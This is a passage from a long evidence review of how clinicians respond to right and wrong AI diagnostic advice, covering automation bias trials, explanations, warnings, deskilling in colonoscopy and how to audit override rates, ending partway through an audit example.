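In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 of the doctors, while for the other 22 the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

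About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Three physicians scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference, with plausible range |
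|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These are averages over all six vignettes. If the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the doctors who received flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the control group. The loss was probably larger among those who read the advice, since about three in ten doctors did not consult ChatGPT.

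The trial's result is hard to interpret because no group worked without ChatGPT. On the three flawed vignettes, the control group had correct advice to rely on. A doctor in the other group who rejected every error would still have had to solve those cases alone, and would probably have scored lower too. So part of the 14-point loss comes from the absence of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. There was also no untrained group, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the loss, but it can't show whether the training reduced it. The sample was small, and the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants where the paper reports 44.

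### The same pattern in hospital medicine and radiology

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, a fall that Mia Bonta cited when she argued for AB 1979. On these figures, a tool would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions were as bad as the biased ones.

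Radiologists did much worse in an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven of them rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

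| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist rated two or three correctly on average, and a very experienced one rated five or six correctly. Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it is unknown how many of the 12 these radiologists would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the system was simulated and that the percentages cannot be applied directly to practice.

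A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, supplies the missing comparison. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Thirty readings per group is very few, but the results point in the same direction as the mammography results.

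Studies differ on how readily clinicians accept wrong AI advice. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and more on its correct advice than its incorrect advice. Ten of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* described over-reliance or a related bias, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the system.

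Part of the problem may also be that wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Requiring a second human opinion would therefore not remove the risk, although a colleague can answer questions.

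### Explanations raise agreement more than they expose errors

Half of the clinicians in Jabbour's 2023 experiment also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest x-ray that most influenced the prediction. Supporters of disclosure would expect these clinicians to notice the biased models. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's university account of the study, describes one model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

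The heatmaps hardly helped, as biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with a heatmap, compared with 11.3 without one. Chance could explain the difference, but the true benefit could also be as large as 7 points, so Jabbour and colleagues did not rule out a useful effect. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how they influenced it. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the ribs may assume that the model detected something in the lung behind them, when it was responding to signs of age in the bones.

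Heatmaps add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

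Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which a doctor should find easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: without an explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and the other two forms produced no clear gain.

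Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with no real explanation. Those given the ranked list followed its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The reasoning was therefore much safer than the list, but no better than a bare answer at helping radiologists catch a mistake.

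The gain over the bare answer must therefore have come mostly from elsewhere. The model was more accurate when asked to reason step by step (80% of cases right, against 75%), and radiologists were somewhat readier to accept its correct diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues counted only cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step form no longer had a significant advantage, though it still did better in another analysis that allowed for the model's accuracy. The figures on wrong advice rest on few cases, since step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20.

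In this experiment, the ranked list was far worse than a single recommendation, whereas the FDA's earlier rule treated a single recommendation as more likely to cause automation bias. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a doctor stops looking for a sixth. One experiment with GPT-4 does not settle the question, but it supports the FDA's decision to drop its claim.

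Other results suggest that explanations can persuade without being right. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, explanations made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained appreciable errors. Reasoning that doctors can check may help them more. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors matched their trust to a system's accuracy better when it used tools whose steps they could check, but they still over-relied on its wrong answers at a rate of 23.9%.

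### Warnings, confidence signals and withheld answers

The simplest remedy is a constant reminder that the software can be wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other possible diagnosis. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time if they saw the warning and 15.3% if they did not. These students were already sceptical, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance on ChatGPT, but a warning that appears beside every answer also doesn't help anyone identify which answers to doubt.

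A warning about a particular answer is more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, posted in June 2026, in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The design partly repeated that of the earlier trial, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the averaged judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

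The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges*, gives its main question as whether the cues make doctors less likely to accept incorrect recommendations. The reported 7.6-point improvement combines results for right and wrong advice, so it can't settle that question. If the cues helped only on the three flawed vignettes, the gain there was about 15 points. But a green light may also have persuaded hesitant doctors to accept good advice, and this could explain some or all of the improvement. Because the same doctors saw both cues, the overall result also can't show which cue worked.

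A hospital that copied the traffic light could also find that it missed real errors. The researchers had planted the errors in their test, so the three rating models had a reasonable chance of spotting them. Several models may share errors that arise naturally, because developers train them on much of the same text, and the light would then be green when all of them were wrong.

If a second program can identify doubtful advice, a hospital could hide that advice instead of marking it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating the same kind of breathing failure. For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its prediction and 50% of the time with it. Replacing the prediction with the message "the model defers to you" restored part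 of the lost accuracy.

It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Those who saw the message left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their work before. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although each had ticked a box confirming that it was not. For patients with this condition, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers knew the right answers and could hide every wrong prediction.

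### Training, order and time

No experiment described here compared trained with untrained doctors, so the evidence for training is mostly indirect. Experienced radiologists were better than inexperienced ones at resisting wrong suggestions, but they gained that experience over years of practice. If a manufacturer meets the EU's requirement on awareness of automation bias with a few training slides, it has no good evidence that the slides will help.

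Asking clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the output has a better rationale, because they then have their own answer to compare it with. The low rate of switching among Kıyak's students, who all answered first, is encouraging. But the study had no group that saw the advice first, and its cases were deliberately ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was clearly wrong.

Judging first may also make advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly improved it if they saw them afterwards. A newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, suggests that this drawback may be small, since doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, the trial compared overall performance, not responses to wrong advice.

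Clinicians would also need to write down how they plan to manage the patient, because wrong AI advice can change the plan even when the diagnosis is correct. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which some radiology residents put a breast image in the correct category but then changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A screen that recorded only the diagnosis would not have shown that the AI had influenced these residents.

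A second look at the patient can also go wrong by making clinicians more confident when they have found nothing new. Residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gave several reasons for changing a rating after seeing AI output, including a finding they had overlooked. When they became more confident without changing the rating, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

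The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images had a time limit. Wrong AI estimates led experts to abandon correct estimates of their own at a rate of about 7%, and the time limit did not raise that rate. But it made the resulting errors larger, because rushed experts moved closer to the AI's figure.

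Giving clinicians more time might therefore make their mistakes less severe without making them much rarer. It would also reduce the savings that hospitals buy the software to get. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

### What reaches the clinician when she decides

The table compares these remedies with the forms of disclosure that the law has favoured.

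| Remedy or disclosure | When it reaches the clinician | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source attributes or model card | Seldom; committees are the main readers | Not tested in these experiments |
| Training | Before she uses the tool | Did not prevent a loss in Qazi's first trial; no untrained group |
| General warning | With every output | No change in Kıyak and colleagues' test, on ambiguous cases |
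| Heatmap | With the output | Small benefit at most, possibly none |
| Step-by-step reasoning | With the output | Followed as often as a bare answer |
| Ranked list of diagnoses | With the output | Followed much more often |
| Rating for each answer | With the output | Better scores overall; effect on wrong advice unclear |
| Withheld answer | In place of the output | Part of the loss recovered, but more undertreatment |
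| Logs of use | After the decision, if at all | None for the current patient |

The documents that the law specifies in most detail, such as source attributes and the instructions that the AI Act requires, are mostly absent from the screen. A nurse responding to a sepsis alarm is unlikely to look for them. Qazi's benchmark cue is interesting because it takes one line that would normally be in a model card and puts it beside the recommendation. It is unknown whether that line helped by itself.

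The patient-specific facts that the FDA recommends showing under its fourth criterion are the most closely related to bedside care. For example, a note that the kidney result is a month old gives the doctor something specific that she can check without understanding the model. None of these experiments tested a display of such facts, which is more worth testing than another heatmap.

### Whether vignettes exaggerate the problem

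Defenders of human review can fairly object that these experiments are unlike clinical work. Half the recommendations shown to one group in Qazi's first trial were flawed, as were 12 of the 40 in Dratsch's study, and a hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong so often. A doctor reading a vignette can't examine the patient again or ask a colleague. She also has less reason to be careful, because a mistake won't hurt a patient or get her sued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect how strong automation bias is.

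There is much less evidence from practice, partly because researchers cannot ethically give doctors deliberately wrong advice about real patients. The most reassuring evidence comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. So these doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But comparing all the notes together could easily miss a few doctors who occasionally followed a bad assessment, and the result would have been the same if doctors had never read the assessments.

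Older automated tools did mislead clinicians in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians accepted wrong advice less often than in the mammography experiment, which supports the objection, but the rate still matters when the drugs include blood thinners.

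Doctors can also over-rely on AI in more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and the researchers again saw a sign of over-reliance.

Qazi's group replies that the problem may well be worse in practice than in the laboratory. In the registration of their first trial, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, they argue that fatigue on long shifts and pressure to work quickly make uncritical acceptance more likely. The direct evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that errors were larger under time pressure but not more frequent, and they cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied on it less.

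The amount of harm also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a hospital's system makes 1,000 recommendations a week and 20 are wrong. If clinicians follow 40% of the wrong ones, eight patients a week receive bad care as a result. If half the recommendations were wrong, as in the flawed group of Qazi's trial, that number would be 200, so the objectors are right that an experiment can greatly overstate the total. But clinicians who have seen months of correct advice may check less carefully than people who saw three errors in an afternoon. If they follow 80% of the wrong recommendations, 16 patients a week receive bad care, even though the system is still right 98% of the time.

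## Whether a clinician's judgement improves on the system's, and whether it lasts

Even clinicians who follow 80% of a system's wrong recommendations reject the other 20%. But they may also reject correct recommendations, and if they introduce more errors than they correct, a law that requires a clinician to take part in the decision needs a justification other than accuracy.

### How two judges can beat one

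Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a system do better together than either does alone. In an invented example, a doctor and a program answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 |

The program gets 85 patients right and the doctor gets 80. They disagree on 25. If the doctor sees the program's answers and always knows which to accept, she gets 95 right. If she tosses a coin in every disagreement, she averages 82.5, more than she would get alone but fewer than the program. She beats the program only if she picks the right answer in at least 16 of the 25 disagreements.

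Suppose the developer then improves the program until it is right about 95 patients, while the doctor's own skill stays the same. There are now only two patients whom she gets right and the program gets wrong, so she has very little to correct. Their answers differ for 19 patients, and she has to choose correctly in at least 18 of those cases to be right more often than the program.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant comparison is between doctors with AI and doctors without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* made this comparison by pooling 23 studies. With AI, clinicians detected 79% of cancers instead of 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of cases without cancer instead of 82%, though the overall gain was not statistically significant. This comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to buy a program that cannot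 lawfully act alone. But the coin-tossing doctor would also pass this test, so legislators can't use it to decide whether the law should require a doctor.

### Combinations usually fall short of the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

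The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

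If that is right, more medical tasks will come to resemble the hotel-review task rather than the bird task as AI improves. However, the experiments are only a rough guide to medicine, because many participants were students or online workers and the results varied widely. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI in advance, as Rajpurkar and Topol recommend for radiology, and their small average gain could have been due to chance.

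*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* is more optimistic, citing a growing number of medical studies in which humans and AI together did better than either alone. But a selection of successes cannot show how common they are. The gain can also be small. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the AI was right about 97% of the time and senior clinicians 96.8%. A formula that gave equal weight to the AI's probability and the clinician's confidence reached 98.1%, although the figures do not all come from the same set of scans. The formula combined the two opinions, so the clinicians did not have to decide when to trust the AI.

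### Diagnostic trials from GPT-4 to GPT-5

The trial that made this problem famous among doctors is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher, which could have been chance, and the true effect probably lay between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they tested none of these explanations.

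In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tried to fix the problem by customising GPT-4 to work with a doctor on a case. They found an improvement whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, which suggests that the way doctors had used GPT-4 was part of the problem.

In a newer trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on harder cases. They recruited 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists. Each could name three possible diagnoses for a case and scored if one was right. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answers.

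| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different scoring, so scores can be compared only within a row. The two later trials contradict Goh's finding that access to a language model barely helps doctors. In both, however, doctors with AI still scored below the AI alone, so neither trial showed complementarity.

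The kidney specialists' main problem was failing to take GPT-5's correct advice, the opposite of automation bias. In the 178 cases where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of their answers, a relative AI reliance of 48%. They changed only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one. This may be weak evidence that they resist bad advice, because the 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers, including those that GPT-5 confirmed, so the doctors may have had few chances to be misled.

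In these trials, "AI alone" also relied on people, who had already questioned and examined each patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them down. Bentegeac and colleagues say that such cases cannot justify replacing doctors. They cite a 2026 review in which language models beat the human comparison group in only a third of head-to-head tests, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Evidence about real patients also emerges gradually, and *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that the models revise their judgement unreliably in response to new evidence.

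In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which came a little closer to practice, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial advantage for either.

### A trial with real patients in Kenya

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reads what the officer enters in the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red light with its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which Penda staff helped write, studied the tool across 39,849 visits and linked it to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

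Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit to patients, though expert reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group's notes.

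Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the tool's advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. The officers followed it fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in 284. An officer may have known something about the patient that the experts did not. Even so, this is some evidence against the idea that clinicians improve on a system's advice by choosing which parts to accept.

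The trial tested the AI tool as a safety net and could not compare the officers with AI acting alone. The tool depended on what the officers had found and typed, so removing them would have removed the examination as well as their judgement.

Doctors may also lose interest. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in a hospital emergency department, found that the tool was safe but that doctors used it less and less over four weeks.

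### Who gains from assistance

The evidence is mixed on whether beginners gain most from AI and experts least, though this is a reasonable guess because experts have fewer errors to correct. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. The benefit in the kidney trial did not clearly vary with experience, specialty or how often doctors already used language models, but Bentegeac and colleagues warn that the trial had too few participants to detect such differences.

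Colonoscopy is a clearer case. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer, and AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

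| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

All seven inexperienced endoscopists had a higher detection rate with the AI on. Among the experienced endoscopists, three had a higher rate and three a lower one, and one endoscopist's rate fell from 28.6% to 20.5%. Some of these individual changes will be due to chance. The experienced group may have trusted the AI less, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

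But the inexperienced group found more polyps even before it had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that its members looked more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps. Years of practice are therefore a poor measure of how well somebody does the task. If Vaccaro's pattern holds in medicine, a hospital needs to know whether a particular clinician is better than the system at a particular task, which it can't tell from a job title. Experience may still help clinicians resist wrong suggestions, as it did in Dratsch's experiment.

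### The Polish colonoscopy study

A clinician who improves on a system today may lose that ability after relying on it for years. In the AMA's survey, most doctors worried about this, at least for trainees. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence.

Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days when it was off in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp that can become cancerous, was found. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets of colonoscopies, and each had done more than 2,000.

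| Period | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points without AI is unlikely to be chance, as the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They add that if AI makes endoscopists worse on the days they work without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. In this study the AI seemed to add about three points, but the endoscopists had done better before it was introduced than they later did with it.

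Detection with the AI on was lower than detection before the centres had the AI, though this difference could be chance. It also suggests another possible explanation, that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without the AI even if clinicians had lost no skill. The patients probably did change, because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

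The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people on a waiting list. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, so they couldn't check whether a busier schedule had made the endoscopists hurry. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, did not change.

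### Replies and later studies

Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London as saying that the findings should temper enthusiasm for adopting AI quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to treating the fall as purely a loss. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They called this skill reallocation and considered it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

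In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, as if they were waiting for its marks instead of searching. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

The Norwegian trial, the most direct follow-up to the Polish study so far, found no significant loss of skill in either group after the AI was withdrawn. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. A loss of skill could therefore be real but temporary.

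The two studies also conflict less than their main results suggest. Among experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the data are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, far too few to show whether they had kept their gains.

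Other studies are more reassuring but weaker. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and the best endoscopists improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, called this "a reassuring signal". But endoscopists may improve through practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study covered only six endoscopists and relied on past records.

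While clinicians routinely use AI, they may therefore become worse at detection without it, but nobody has shown a lasting loss. The evidence also covers only one visual skill. Doctors who let a language model do their diagnostic reasoning could lose a quite different skill, but these studies cannot show whether they would.

### What accuracy data cannot settle

Accuracy data can show whether one version of a system makes fewer mistakes with a clinician than without one, for a defined task and group of patients. The MASAI trial answered a question of this kind about a second reader. If the clinician does not reduce mistakes, people who want to keep her have to give other reasons.

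Trial results can't determine who ought to be responsible for a mistake, but they do affect who can fairly be blamed. If a nurse's corrections are no better than chance, blaming her for failing to correct the system is very hard to defend.

Accuracy scores also leave out what the patient wants. In the kidney trial, every case had one right diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* used treatment questions with no single right answer, but it still scored its 92 doctors against an expert-written guide, which can't determine what a particular patient would accept. Somebody has to ask the patient, but this is a reason to use a clinician only if clinicians are better at asking than software, or if patients would rather talk to a person.

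A clinician's value in unusual cases is partly a matter of accuracy, but averages can hide it. Suppose that removing the doctor would prevent 100 trivial errors in 10,000 cases but cause two deaths that she would have prevented. The average error rate would still fall. Researchers could measure such deaths in principle, but Agweyu and colleagues report simulations in which detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Without that evidence, supporters of keeping the doctor cannot assume that clinicians catch rare disasters either, especially since many of the doctors who were shown planted errors missed them.

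The last reason is that systems change. Agweyu and colleagues tie their results to one version of the model, and the figures may no longer apply when a vendor replaces it. A clinician can notice that the model's answers have begun to differ from hers more often only if she still works out her own, and if her skill has faded she may wrongly blame herself for the difference. To catch such changes, hospitals need some clinicians who can still do the task unaided, though not one on every case. van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off.

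## How to design an audit that tells support from replacement

Switching the AI off for a while shows whether clinicians can still do a task without it. Finding out whether they use that ability when the AI is on requires an audit of their decisions. Researchers have already used some of the necessary tests in medicine, planting errors in clinical work and recording doctors' judgements before and after advice. Airports use a related test on baggage screeners. Other parts of the audit are only proposals, and no hospital is known to have combined all the parts.

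### Two clinics with the same override rate

Suppose two clinics use the same program, which recommends either a scan or no scan for each patient. At each clinic it makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and the doctors at each clinic override 80 of the 1,000. Since there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it, and overriding a right one always introduces an error.

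| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 of 900 | 72 of 900 |
| Correct final decisions | 94.0% | 83.6% |

The program alone would be right 90% of the time. The doctors at clinic A raise that accuracy and those at clinic B lower it, but an inspector who saw only the override rate would think the clinics were identical.

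The inspector needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations doctors reject, and what share of the right ones. At clinic A these shares are 60% and 2.2%. At clinic B both are 8%, so the doctors there spot errors no better than if they had rejected 80 recommendations at random.

A little algebra shows how the figures fit together. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that doctors reject, and *f* the share of right ones that they reject. Then:

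- override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*
- correct decisions = (1 − *w*) × (1 − *f*) + *w* × *c*

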